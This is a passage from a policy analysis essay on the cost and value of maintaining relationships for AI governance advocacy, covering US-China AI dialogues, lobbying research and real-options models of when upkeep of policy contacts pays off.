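Unofficial contacts continued throughout the gap. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) helps run a dialogue on AI and security with American experts. By November 2025 the dialogue had gone through 13 rounds, while the governments had met once. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) describes the latest round, in Dubai. More than 30 people took part, including Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense. They worked through specific scenarios, discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers, and compared what each side meant by "loss of control".

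The National Committee on United States–China Relations (NCUSCR, 2025) also published a consensus text from a dialogue on the digital economy in October 2025, in which both delegations recognised that AI poses risks no country can deal with alone. In August 2026, MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reported on a third set of talks, which mixed Chinese officials with think-tank experts and American participants in a format diplomats call Track 1.5.

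CISS argues that unofficial dialogue keeps communication going and builds expert consensus that can eventually support official talks. That is plausible, but CISS is not a neutral judge of its own work. Convincing evidence would be an official who credited the unofficial talks, a participant who joined a government delegation, or a distinctive idea that passed from an unofficial paper into an official text. The public record of the reopening contains no clear example of these. The September agreement is only a few lines long and too general to trace to a particular source.

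Track II also appears to have done little to restart the talks. Officials restarted them through the trade negotiations after Anthropic's announcement. The Asia Society says that American officials, including those who test models, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, even at international summits that both attended.

Track II may matter more at the next stage. If the governments start comparing test methods, they'll need people who understand both the technology and the other side's vocabulary. The Asia Society considers China's AI safety researchers the most likely source of that expertise. It suggests watching whether Zeng Yi, who leads a safety institute in Beijing, joins the Chinese delegation. His presence would at least show that the government was drawing on people foreign researchers already know.

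### Why former officials want the talks

Some former officials value a channel even if it never leads to an agreement. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, called dialogue a matter of national self-preservation (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Talking to Chinese officials shows Americans where China is going with AI, where it has succeeded or failed, and where it is vulnerable.

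This argument doesn't depend on trust, so it applies even to a shallow channel. It may also help explain why such channels stay shallow. If American officials attend partly to learn about China's weaknesses, Chinese officials will presumably guess this and say less.

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of CISS, thought it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue while AI advanced so quickly and incidents multiplied. An incident channel is useful mainly during an incident, which would be a bad time to set one up if the two governments suspected each other of an attack.

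### The military talks that China cancelled

In 2022, China suspended military talks with the United States to protest Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Pelosi was then Speaker of the US House. China cancelled talks between regional commanders, regular talks on defence policy, and meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a 1998 arrangement for officers to discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air.

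Contact never stopped completely. The American and Chinese defence ministers met in Cambodia in November 2022. But China refused a call between the ministers after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. In June, a new Chinese minister, Li Shangfu, who was under American sanctions, refused a meeting in Singapore. China removed Li in October, and in November Biden and Xi agreed to resume military talks at the same summit where they started the AI talks.

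The two countries' most senior officers spoke in December 2023 for the first time in 17 months. The defence policy talks resumed in January 2024 with their 17th round. Michael Chase, the Pentagon official who led the previous round in September 2021, also led this one, but China sent a different general. Officers met again under the maritime agreement in April 2024, 28 months after their last meeting.

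The cancelled meetings were meant to make accidents less likely, but they may have mattered less than either their supporters or critics assume. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky interceptions of its aircraft in the two years from autumn 2021, more than in the previous decade. The increase began before China cancelled the talks, and American commanders reported a fall soon after the November summit, months before the maritime officers met. Chinese pilots seem to have been responding to political orders.

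In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing AI channel that draws on experience with the maritime agreement. They find that the two countries can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both see some value in taking part. But China cancelled the maritime meetings even though they were regular and narrow in scope. It had also frozen military exchanges in 2010 over an American arms sale to Taiwan. Cancelling talks is an effective protest because the other side wants them. Upkeep can't prevent such cancellations, and a well-designed AI channel may be just as tempting to cancel.

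The revived talks were also fragile. In November 2024 China's defence minister declined to meet his American counterpart in Laos, again because of arms sales to Taiwan. In September 2026, nearly three years after the talks resumed, the two militaries were still promising to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to the text Xinhua published.

### The Dartmouth Conference

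The Dartmouth Conference, an unofficial dialogue between Americans and Soviets, began in October 1960, five months after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and a summit in Paris collapsed. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, brought together prominent private citizens from both countries at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire.

Its third meeting took place during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and the participants decided to continue. A conversation there led Cousins to carry messages between President Kennedy, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and Pope John XXIII. Cousins's conversations with Khrushchev helped sustain the negotiations that produced the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests. The treaty had many other causes, but the route from an unofficial meeting to the leaders is clear. Nobody has yet traced a comparable route for AI.

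The conference has had long gaps since it began in 1960, though it is often described as continuous. No full conference met between 1964 and 1969, during the escalation of the Vietnam War. Full conferences stopped again after 1990 and resumed in 2014, after Russia had seized Crimea and while the United States was cutting official contacts.

A smaller group on regional conflicts, formed in the early 1980s, kept working for much of the longer gap. Its first leaders were Harold Saunders, a former American diplomat, and Yevgeny Primakov, who became Russia's foreign minister in 1996. Most of the Cold War participants had retired or died by 2014, but the organisers could still call on some people who had worked together before. So a few people meeting about one subject preserved part of a much larger network, much as the National Woman's Party did for American feminism.

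Private foundations supported the Dartmouth conference, but there is no good public figure for its annual cost. The costs of the official talks on AI and military affairs are no easier to find, because they are included in ministry budgets without being listed separately. Dartmouth is famous partly because it survived, so its record probably makes unofficial talks look better than they usually are.

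### Does political will matter more than upkeep?

The two US-China cases suggest that leaders can reopen a channel quickly once they want to, whether or not anyone has maintained it. The presidents reached an agreement on AI talks about five weeks after Anthropic's announcement. But the meetings took longer to arrange, and some resumed much sooner than others.

| Talks | Leaders agreed | First contact | Weeks between |
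|---|---|---|---|
| Call between most senior officers | November 2023 | December 2023 | 5 |
| Defence policy talks | November 2023 | January 2024 | 8 |
| Maritime safety meetings | November 2023 | April 2024 | 20 |
| AI talks, newly created | November 2023 | May 2024 | 26 |
| Call between regional commanders | November 2023 | September 2024 | 43 |
| AI talks, reopened | May 2026 | September 2026 | 18 |

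The defence policy talks had already gone through 16 rounds and restarted in eight weeks. The regional commanders had no routine of calls to resume and took more than five times as long. The one AI meeting in Geneva apparently left little to reuse, since reopening those talks took only eight weeks less than creating them had. Even that difference may be due to the convenient date of the trade consultations.

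These are only six cases, and some talks are more sensitive than others, which would also affect how long they took. Still, the pattern fits the idea that leaders decide whether a channel reopens, while established procedures help officials restart it sooner.

The AI talks had lapsed, but Bessent and his Chinese counterparts had been meeting about trade, and they added AI to their agenda. Without those meetings, the presidents' May agreement might have taken much longer to put into practice. Keeping one channel in regular use can therefore make it easier to reopen another, even on a different subject. These cases don't show what happens when no channel has been maintained.

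Another possibility is that reopened channels stay shallow until officials rebuild trust. The AI talks are certainly shallow so far, with an alert line that has no publicly named staff. But the Geneva meeting, held before the silence, was shallow too. There was no deep trust to lose, so the AI case can't show how much damage the gap did. The military talks are better evidence, because they had decades of history and were still easily disrupted a year after they resumed. But the dispute over Taiwan explains at least as much of that fragility as the missed meetings do.

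The AI talks now share the risks of the trade negotiations that revived them. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If it collapses before the AI talks have their own officials or meetings, the governments could lose both channels at once.

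## What upkeep costs when no policy result is possible

A foreign ministry pays its diplomats whether or not they have talks to attend, but an advocacy group has to raise money for an adviser who, in a quiet year, mostly meets people who can't pass any policy. The adviser's time is usually the largest cost of maintaining these relationships, and some of the other costs never appear in the group's accounts.

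### Where the time and money go

A short meeting takes up much of a day. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, offers British parliamentarians a 45-minute briefing. Two of its staff led most of the early briefings, according to García Martínez in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Someone first has to get the appointment, and García Martínez advises relentless follow-up when a parliamentarian doesn't answer. Afterwards the adviser has to send whatever they promised and write notes a colleague could use.

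Part of the meeting should go to ordinary conversation. García Martínez (2026), in *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, recalls an MP who offered to queue for coffee when a short meeting was already running late. García Martínez said no to save time, and was dismayed when a colleague said yes. The colleague later explained that visitors who rush through their talking points seem to want to make a sale and leave.

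Events take more people than their organisers expect. Oxford Martin School's *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament* describes a day on which two professors and three research affiliates talked to parliamentarians about their work. Having five people helped because some bookings overlapped, some conversations ran on, and everyone needed breaks. If each person's time costs $100 an hour, an eight-hour day for five people costs $4,000, not counting preparation or travel.

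Staying in touch also takes up the contact's attention. García Martínez notes that British parliamentarians often have only two to five staff for everything they do. If an adviser asks a contact for two 45-minute meetings and four 15-minute calls a year, that takes two and a half hours. Forty organisations asking for the same would take 100 hours. A group that gets in touch too often with too little to say may use up the goodwill it was trying to preserve.

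Competition for ministers' attention is fiercer. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza counted at least 530 documented meetings on AI between British ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. lgonza and a co-author belong to a community that works with ControlAI, but the count comes from government disclosures. Michael Munger, reviewing a book by the political scientist Amy McKay for the Independent Institute, describes a strong inverse relation between officials' willingness to be lobbied and their power over policy. An adviser who spends upkeep time wherever it's welcome will therefore tend to have the least influential contacts.

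Hours spent maintaining relationships could instead go to work such as drafting the blueprints for future regulation that Whittlestone recommends. Salaries are only a rough measure of this loss. If only one person in a group can write a workable definition of a frontier model, the group loses more than a month's pay when that person spends a month on coffee meetings.

Advisers may also quit because nothing they do seems to produce a result. None of the turnover research covered so far measures how often this happens in advocacy. As a rough illustration, suppose that a quiet year raises an adviser's chance of leaving from 15% to 25%, and that hiring and training a replacement costs $50,000. The extra expected cost is 0.10 × $50,000, or $5,000 a year. If the adviser has 60 contacts and half the handovers fail, each departure also loses 30 contacts, which raises the expected loss by three contacts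 a year.

### A budget for 60 contacts

The budget below covers one adviser who maintains 60 contacts. Its figures are assumptions, and a group could easily substitute its own.

The adviser earns $100,000 a year, and payroll taxes, benefits, office space and management add another 50%. Holidays, training and internal meetings leave 1,500 usable hours, so each hour costs $100. The adviser meets every contact twice a year, which takes four hours per meeting including preparation and follow-up, and calls or writes to each of them four other times, which takes an hour each. The adviser also spends 300 hours a year following AI policy closely enough to be worth talking to and keeping track of who has changed jobs.

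| Yearly cost | Full schedule | Half as much contact |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings (120 or 60) | $48,000 | $24,000 |
| Calls and notes (240 or 120) | $24,000 | $12,000 |
| Following the subject and tracking job changes | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Local travel and coffee, $25 a meeting | $3,000 | $1,500 |
| Two events at $4,000 each | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Total | $113,000 | $75,500 |
| Cost per contact | $1,883 | $1,258 |

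The full schedule takes 1,020 hours, about two-thirds of the adviser's usable year. Halving contact cuts the cost by only a third, because the adviser still has to follow the subject and the group still holds its events. Dropping one contact saves $1,250, well below the average cost of $1,883 per contact.

The workload is heavy but possible. lgonza reports that one ControlAI staff member met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months, a rate of 133 a year. ControlAI's UK team of about three held just over 160 meetings in 16 months, or roughly 40 a year for each adviser. The UK team was approaching strangers, often went in pairs, and also worked on parliamentary debates and an amendment to a government bill, so an adviser who already knows everyone could probably hold more meetings than that.

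Sending a second person to every meeting, in case the adviser resigns, takes two extra hours each time. This adds $24,000 a year and raises the cost per contact to $2,283. A group might do this only for the ten or fifteen people it most needs to keep as contacts.

The yearly figure understates the cost of upkeep because some contacts leave. House staff turnover has averaged 18.5% a year over the long run. If the group's contacts leave at that rate, 44% will still be in the same office after four years. The group stops spending on people once they leave, so over the four years it spends an average of about $5,700 per original contact, assuming new contacts take over the departed ones' share of the fixed costs. That is roughly $12,900 for each original contact still in place at the end.

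Levin and colleagues' results for dormant ties suggest that an adviser could safely see less of officials they already know well. Newer contacts seem riskier to neglect, based on Burt's study of bankers. An adviser might keep the full schedule for newer contacts and halve it to one meeting and two calls a year for officials they know well.

### Sitting on standards committees

Technical standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) keep meeting in years when no policy result is possible, and their decisions can later shape how companies comply with a law. Large companies employ people whose main job is to attend these meetings, while AI safety researchers tend to fit them in around teaching, management and fundraising. One academic who serves on several international working groups complains that the same few people from universities and civil society are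 at all of them, and that everyone is exhausted.

Attendance alone achieves little. Members have influence if they draft proposals and follow them up between meetings, and this work takes most of the time a seat requires. A committee might hold two week-long meetings abroad each year and a two-hour call every fortnight. With travel days, the meetings would take 96 hours and the calls about 50, and drafting might take another 100. At $100 an hour and $3,000 a trip, one seat would cost about $30,600 a year, as much as maintaining 16 contacts on the full schedule.

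An adviser who sits on a committee gets to know officials and company engineers through shared work, and doesn't have to invent reasons to call them. But a member who misses a year will come back to find that other people have settled the text.

### Upkeep as a by-product

Charbel-Raphael (2026), in *The invisible side of AI governance*, describes relationships that grow out of work an official wants. He co-founded the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which advises ministers' offices in Paris and several international bodies. When he was new to policy, he would deliver prepared talking points about AI risk whether or not the other person had any use for them, an approach he calls the bazooka. It suits an adviser who expects only one meeting, and it's tolerable in a parliament with hundreds of members, but it can ruin a relationship in a government where three or four connected people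 decide AI policy.

He now answers officials' questions before pressing his own. He finds out what an official is working on that month, then sends a short note on a problem that puzzles them or introduces them to someone who can help, even if the subject isn't his main concern. Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question closer to AI risk. Because the two trust each other by then, the official is more likely to take a worrying answer seriously.

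The public does not see about 70% of CeSIA's work, which is mainly private memos and letters to a single policymaker. Some of this work changes official texts. CeSIA helped add questions on whistleblower protection to a G7-initiated reporting questionnaire for AI companies. A UNESCO working group's draft report on AI "red lines" covered only how people use AI, so CeSIA wrote a section on how AI systems themselves must not behave.

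The cost of work the group would have done anyway isn't really upkeep. If half of the 720 hours that the adviser in the budget spends on meetings, calls and notes went to such work, upkeep would cost $77,000 a year, or $1,283 per contact. That is only slightly more than upkeep would cost if the adviser halved contact, and the contacts would still hear from the adviser as often as before. They would also see the adviser's work, and Dahlander and McFarland's study of academics suggests that this is what keeps people collaborating.

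The saving disappears if officials ask mainly about subjects outside the group's work. A note on data-centre permits may please a minister's adviser, but an AI safety group has to count the whole cost of writing it as upkeep. In a very quiet year, officials may have no questions about AI risk.

CeSIA has also had to leave other work undone. Charbel-Raphael thinks briefing the two or three people who matter in the French executive is a better use of time than trying to persuade a whole parliament, but with three times the staff he would happily put a third of them on parliamentary work. He admits access to the executive is fragile because it depends on who holds office that year. France is due to elect a new president in spring 2027. CeSIA's contacts may take little work to maintain because there are so few of them, but it could lose nearly all of them at once.

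### Staying welcome

In the comments on Charbel-Raphael's post, a reader who works in French AI policy objected that nobody corrects invisible work. A bad private memo may escape the criticism and reputational damage that a bad public report brings, and its author may never learn why the official stopped replying. Since so few officials matter, one careless organisation could end access for all the others without anyone noticing. The same reader doubted how much CeSIA had achieved, because it's very hard to tell who caused a change made in private. Charbel-Raphael replied that he claims credit only for results that outsiders can check, or soon will be able to.

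The reader's other objection was that a trusted adviser is tempted to avoid upsetting the people they advise. Someone who has spent two years becoming welcome in a minister's office has a lot to lose by raising an awkward subject, and may slow the changes they went there to promote. Charbel-Raphael partly accepts this. He writes that advisers must at some point say what they believe about the risks, or they may become sycophants.

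Advisers have a hard time detecting this temptation in themselves. Charbel-Raphael measures success partly by how often official documents adopt CeSIA's recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI has pointed out to him that officials mostly adopt language they already find acceptable. An adviser who slowly softened every memo might therefore see this measure improve.

ControlAI's experience suggests that advisers can overestimate how much they need to soften their message. When it first showed its campaign statement to MPs and their staff, they said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word, and by May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed. García Martínez concludes that a few early warnings are a small sample, and that a group should want far more evidence before dropping a central part of its message than before changing a minor one.

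Most of the signatories, though, were backbench MPs, peers or members of the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had hundreds of people to approach, so its campaign could work even if half of them refused. Being frank is riskier when there are only three people to talk to. People with real power generally can't sign statements, as Charbel-Raphael points out, so the campaign shows little about whether a minister's adviser would keep taking calls from someone equally blunt.

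A group could limit both problems with fairly little effort. A colleague who has no relationship with the official could read each memo before it goes out and ask what the group believes but the memo leaves out. The group could also publish most memos after a year, if the officials agree, so outsiders could check their quality.

### What firms do with their own money

Companies face the same choice between staying in touch and stopping, and those that lobby usually continue. *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2013) tracked the lobbying disclosures of 3,260 listed American companies from 1998 to 2006. Only 10% of the companies ever lobbied, but one that lobbied in a given year had a 92% chance of doing so the next. In a typical year, 96% of lobbying spending came from companies that had also lobbied the year before.

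Large companies with a lot at stake would probably lobby every year anyway, so Kerr and colleagues tried to separate the effect of past lobbying from that of size, industry and other lasting differences. In one of their main models, lobbying in one year raised the chance of lobbying the next by 65 percentage points. In another, which probably understates the effect, the increase was 44 points.

They attribute this to start-up costs and experience. A company that begins to lobby has to find the right lobbyists, teach them its business, choose its aims, and learn who its allies and opponents are. It also has to win policymakers' trust. In a simplified version of their model, let π be the profit or loss from lobbying this year, V the value of being able to lobby next year without starting again, and F the start-up cost. A company that already lobbies continues if

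π + V ≥ 0

but a newcomer starts only if

π + V ≥ F

Suppose lobbying would lose $20,000 this year, V is $60,000 and F is $100,000. The existing lobbyist continues because −$20,000 + $60,000 is still positive. A newcomer with otherwise identical prospects stays out because it would also have to pay F. Kerr and colleagues couldn't estimate the costs in dollars, but they found that median spending among newcomers who kept lobbying rose from $74,000 at first to about $200,000 over several years.

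A further test came from a sudden change in immigration law. In 2004 the yearly limit on H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners, fell from 195,000 to 65,000, on a date that earlier laws had fixed. Kerr and colleagues ranked 171 companies with many patents by how many such workers they had applied to hire. In the top fifth, among companies that had already lobbied on something, the share lobbying on skilled immigration rose from 28% before the change to 48% after it. None of the top-fifth companies that hadn't lobbied before started to. There can't have been many of those, but among all 3,260 companies, only Nike began lobbying on the issue without having recently lobbied on any other.

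This is good evidence that organisations rarely build a lobbying operation from scratch when an issue becomes urgent. Starting late must be hard, or at least look hard to the people deciding whether to do it.

The study also offers limited evidence of how fast the advantage fades. In its most detailed model, a company that had skipped one year was about 35 percentage points more likely to lobby than one that had been out for longer. After two missed years, the difference was only 5 or 6 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In a simpler model, the effect was much smaller and uncertain even for one missed year, so the estimates are shaky. They seem less encouraging than Levin and colleagues' results for dormant ties, but a company that stays out for two years may have lost interest in lobbying even though its old contacts might have been glad to hear from it.

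### Lobbyists as insurance

Many companies seem to pay lobbyists more for protection against bad surprises than for particular laws. The political scientists Timothy LaPira and Herschel Thomas call this political insurance, according to Roll Call's *Book Explores How Lobbyists Fill a Void in Congress* (2017). LaPira said that with the right lobbyists "chances are you're not going to get hurt". He and Thomas found that 52% of registered federal lobbyists had worked in the federal government, and that this group earned $4.40 for every dollar other lobbyists earned. A company that hires several of them has someone who will hear early about a threatening proposal and knows how to stop it.

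In *Revolving door lobbyists and interest representation*, LaPira and Thomas (2014) inferred that well-connected former congressional staff were selling access to decision-makers. In their later book, they put more weight on knowledge of how government works, which lasts much longer than a tie to a former boss. If that's right, part of what companies maintain is knowledge rather than relationships.

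Liu (2021), in *How Revolving-Door Lobbyists Win in Interest Group Politics*, tested the insurance idea on four industries from 2006 to 2016. Listed companies have to describe their risks in annual reports, so Liu counted how often those reports used words such as "regulation" and "Congress". When companies in an industry wrote more about policy risk, former officials made up a larger share of the industry's lobbyists, which seems to fit the insurance idea.

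### Why advocates can't simply copy them

A company that has a quiet year on one issue is often busy on another, so a contact who is no use on immigration this year may be useful on tax. Microsoft listed nine issues in a single report covering the first half of 2005, and 60% of companies that lobbied two years running changed their set of issues. An AI governance group can't spread the cost of upkeep across issues like this, so the fact that thousands of executives pay for lobbying every year is weak evidence that upkeep is worth the money for such a group.

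Companies can also afford to lobby for a decade without asking whether it works. Those that lobbied spent an average of $475,000 a year on it, less than a hundredth of 1% of their average sales of $5.4 billion. An advocacy group with a budget of $1 million would have to spend 11% of it to cover the $113,000 in the example.

Lobbyists have good reason to keep clients from asking whether the lobbying works. Liu argues that former officials' main advantage is skill in claiming credit, which they learned in politics. When lobbying on farm and food spending, former officials with general political experience asked for modest changes and then came close to getting them. Clients were also more likely to keep hiring former officials than other lobbyists. A company might therefore keep lobbying because its lobbyist is good at appearing successful. Advisers who report to foundations could learn to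 do the same.

Companies also keep paying for lobbying because their rivals do. Munger compares lobbying to a tug of war in which both sides strain and the rope hardly moves. Neither side can safely stop, so each may be right to continue even though together they achieve almost nothing. This reason does apply to AI policy, where companies that oppose regulation are unlikely to stop visiting ministers just because the subject has gone quiet.

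The biggest difference between a company that likes the current rules and a group that wants a new law is what counts as success. In a year when the rules don't change, the company gets what it paid for, while the group gets nothing yet. "Sixty percent of the time, nothing happens," the political scientist Frank Baumgartner says in Miller-McCune's *K Street and the Status Quo* (2010), which calls preserving the status quo lobbying's greatest success.

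That difference has narrowed for AI governance groups. In 2024 they had few laws to protect, but now they have the state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Even in a year when Congress will pass nothing they want, it is worth paying to keep up a relationship with a contact who can warn them that someone in Congress has slipped a clause overriding those laws into an unrelated bill.

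## When upkeep is worth more than new building

A funder in a quiet year has much the same problem as the owner of an idle drillship, a vessel that drills for oil in deep water. The daily rent for a large drillship fell from about $620,000 at the end of 2012 to $200,000 four years later, after the oil price crashed. An owner can idle a ship and keep paying for maintenance, or scrap it to save that money and have to buy another if the market recovers.

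Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* sets out the standard way to think about such decisions. Most investments are hard to undo and the future is uncertain, so it can be worth paying to keep an option open. In one of their models, a firm can build a plant, run it, mothball it, restart it or scrap it. Each move has a cost, and the model gives the price at which each becomes worthwhile.

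In *Oversupply of Offshore Drilling Rigs and Optimal Strategy*, Martin and Brandão applied this model to drillships. They assumed a new ship cost $346.5 million, an idle one cost $5.5 million a year to maintain and $60 million to restart, and a working one cost $125,000 a day to run.

| Decision | Daily rent at which it pays |
|---|---|
| Buy a new ship | Above $384,000 |
| Restart an idle ship | Above $203,000 |
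| Idle a working ship | Below $69,000 |
| Scrap an idle ship | Below $61,000 |

The average rent for a ship in December 2018, adjusted for days without work, was about $114,000. At that rent, the owner of a working ship should keep it running at a loss of $11,000 a day, while the owner of an idle ship should leave it idle, because switching is expensive and the rent may soon change. Companies that lobby behave similarly, and those already lobbying continue through years that would deter a newcomer.

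Idling a ship is better than scrapping it only if maintenance costs less than about $7 million a year and restarting costs less than about $85 million. Ship rents also have to be volatile, because if they barely moved there would be no recovery to wait for. Political interest in AI safety is easily volatile enough to meet this condition.

The case for upkeep is weaker for relationships than for drillships. Maintaining an idle drillship for a year costs under 2% of the price of a new one. In the budget for 60 contacts, each contact cost about $1,900 a year. If building a similar tie cost $20,000, upkeep would be over 9% of the replacement cost, and the contact could still leave for a law firm.

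But a contact whom an adviser stops calling may still answer in three years, so the lapsed tie is more like an idle ship than a scrapped one. In *cold stacking*, a shipowner lays off the whole crew. This costs less than *warm stacking*, which keeps part of the crew aboard, but restarting the ship costs more. At the end of 2018, owners had warm-stacked 34 of the 52 idle drillships. An adviser who meets a contact twice a year is keeping the tie warm, and one who just keeps good notes and sends an occasional email is keeping it cold. Funders will usually be choosing between these two rather than dropping the contact entirely, since keeping someone's phone number costs almost nothing.

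### Social capital as an investment

*An Economic Approach to Social Capital* (Glaeser, Laibson and Sacerdote, 2002) applies the economics of investment to people's social lives. It defines an individual's social capital as the social characteristics, including charisma and the size of their Rolodex, that help them gain from dealing with others. This capital takes time to build, and it loses part of its value each year and more if the person moves away.

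Their model predicts that people invest less in social capital if it depreciates faster, if they expect to move, or if they have fewer years left to use it. For an advocacy group, the equivalents are familiarity that fades quickly, a contact who is likely to change jobs, and a date after which the tie will no longer matter.

Glaeser and colleagues tested these predictions on American surveys from 1972 to 1998, which counted the types of organisation people belonged to. People in their forties belonged to about 0.5 more types on average than people over 60, and people more likely to move belonged to fewer. However, the researchers had to infer the likelihood of moving from age, marital status and family, which could affect membership directly. Glaeser and Redlick, in *Social Capital and Urban Growth*, later found that the prospect of leaving a declining area didn't seem to affect investment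 in social capital.

It is therefore uncertain whether people behave as the model predicts. A funder can still use the model to decide how to act, because it adds up the future benefits of a relationship and compares them with the cost.

### The most to pay for one relationship

Suppose that policy windows open at random, at an average rate of λ (lambda) a year, and that having a particular tie alive when one opens is worth G dollars. The tie decays at a yearly rate of δ without upkeep and δ′ with it. Upkeep costs c a year for as long as the tie lasts. The funder's discount rate, r, is the rate at which future money loses value compared with money today. (In the earlier formula for reviving lapsed ties, r had a different meaning.)

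If only the next window counts, the tie without upkeep is worth

V = λG / (r + λ + δ)

The top of the fraction is the expected gain per year. The bottom adds up the three reasons the gain can't continue forever: the funder discounts the future, the window comes and goes, and the tie decays. With upkeep, the tie is worth

V′ = (λG − c) / (r + λ + δ′)

Upkeep pays if V′ is greater than V, which simplifies to

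c < λ(δ − δ′)G / (r + λ + δ)

The right-hand side is V multiplied by the preventable decay, δ − δ′. So if upkeep prevents the loss of a tenth of a tie's value each year, it's worth spending up to a tenth of that value on it each year.

For example, if a window opens every four years on average (λ = 0.25), with r = 0.05, δ = 0.30, δ′ = 0.20 and G = $2 million, the tie is worth about $833,000 without upkeep. The ceiling on upkeep is then about $83,000 a year. If upkeep could prevent all the decay, the ceiling would be $250,000 a year.

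That doesn't mean the group should spend $83,000 on one contact. If $2,000 is enough to reduce decay from 30% to 20%, the group gains nothing by spending the other $81,000.

G is the hardest number to estimate. If a funder valued a good clause in a law at $20 million and thought the contact raised the chance of getting it by ten percentage points, G would be $2 million. Few contacts are that useful. But with the other inputs unchanged, upkeep at $2,000 a year pays as long as G is above $48,000, so the contact has to raise the chance by only about a quarter of a percentage point. A committee's chief counsel could easily do that, though the fiftieth person on a contact list might not.

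The ceiling also depends on details that the basic example leaves out:

- If the contact works in an office that 37% of staff leave each year, with the same ten points of preventable decay on top, the ceiling falls to $65,000. The tie is less likely to last until a window opens, however often the adviser calls.
- If the group could quickly revive half of the ties that fade through lack of contact, preventable decay would be only 0.05 and the ceiling about $45,000.
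- If the group could use the tie in every future window, and not just the next, the ceiling would rise to $143,000.

### Saving an old tie or building a new one

A group could pass this test and still be wasting money, because building new ties might be cheaper. If upkeep costs c per tie per year and prevents a share δ − δ′ of the ties from lapsing, each tie it saves costs c / (δ − δ′). Upkeep is the better choice if

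c / (δ − δ′) < b

where b is the cost of building an equally good tie. At $2,000 a year and a preventable decay of 0.10, the group has to maintain ten ties to save one, so each saved tie costs $20,000. If preventable decay is 0.20, a saved tie costs $10,000.

This comparison doesn't require an estimate of λ or G, because a saved tie and an equally good new one are worth the same when a window opens. A funder can therefore use it without knowing when Congress will next act.

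For example, suppose a group wants to keep 100 ties in use, and spending $2,000 a year on upkeep for each would reduce its yearly losses from 30 ties to 20. If a new tie costs $25,000, the group would spend $750,000 a year on 30 replacements without upkeep, or $700,000 with it ($200,000 on upkeep and $500,000 on 20 replacements). If a new tie costs $15,000, the group would spend $450,000 without upkeep and $500,000 with it, so it should skip upkeep and replace the ties it loses. Even with upkeep, the group has to build 20 new ties a year.

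No study reports what a new policy relationship costs, but ControlAI's record allows a rough guess. Its British advisers each held roughly 40 meetings a year. At the earlier budget's $150,000 per adviser, each meeting cost about $3,750. If one meeting in five led to a working relationship, each relationship cost nearly $19,000. The true figure could easily be half or double that, because the team also did other work and one in five is a guess.

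With a preventable decay of 0.10, upkeep and new building cost about the same on average, but a group can do better by choosing which contacts to maintain. Upkeep helps most with contacts who are likely to stay in post but would soon forget the adviser. It helps little with those who are about to leave, or with old friends who would take the call anyway. One extra contact added $1,250 to the earlier budget, and at that rate a saved tie would cost only $12,500.

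### New ties that aren't as good

The comparison assumes that the new tie is as good as the old one, but new ties often decay faster, as they did among Burt's bankers. If 60% of new ties and 80% of established ones survive the next year, a group must build four new ties to have as many left as it would by keeping three established ones. Building a new tie for $15,000 is then no better value than keeping an established one for $20,000.

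New ties also take time to become useful. If that takes τ (tau) years and only the next window counts, the new tie is worth

e^(−(r + λ)τ)

times as much as one that is ready now. With τ = 1 and the earlier inputs, that comes to 74%. A $15,000 tie that takes a year to build is therefore equivalent to one that costs about $20,000 and works immediately. If it also decays faster, the equivalent cost rises to about $27,000 and upkeep clearly wins.

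On the other hand, a group can choose new contacts to suit current politics. An old contact who has moved to the agriculture committee may be loyal and well informed but less useful now than a stranger on the commerce committee. A new tie only has to be as useful as the old one is now, so it may take little to build. The group should compare that with what it would take to save the old tie.

Upkeep may also be worth more when a group needs several contacts at once. Suppose a bill needs help from one contact in the House and one in the Senate, and upkeep raises each contact's chance of still being there from 70% to 80%. The chance that both are there rises from 49% to 64%. If either contact would be enough, the chance rises only from 91% to 96%. So a group should be more willing to maintain contacts who do different jobs than contacts who could replace one another.

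The general evidence for such effects is weak. *The Economic Approach to Social Capital*, a 2000 working paper by Glaeser, Laibson and Sacerdote, listed complementarities among its findings, meaning that one person's social capital makes other people's more valuable. In the 2002 version, people belonged to more organisations if others of the same religion in the same area did, but the relationship disappeared when the researchers used a method meant to separate influence from similarity. That result is about groups such as Methodists in Cleveland, though. Because a bill has to pass both chambers, relationships in one may still make relationships in the other more valuable.

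### When more money and people arrive

More money for AI policy could greatly change what it takes to build ties. Well-funded groups can hire former congressional staff who bring contacts with them, and a bigger field has more people who can make introductions. But legislators' offices won't have any more time. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm's essay on how AI advocates can prepare for a crisis, counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists already in Washington, over six for every member of Congress.

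Martin and Brandão leave this kind of competition out of their model by assuming that no other firm enters the market, which they acknowledge simplifies the drilling business. If many owners restart their ships at once, the rent falls. Similarly, if fifty organisations hire policy advisers in the same year, each will find it harder to get a meeting.

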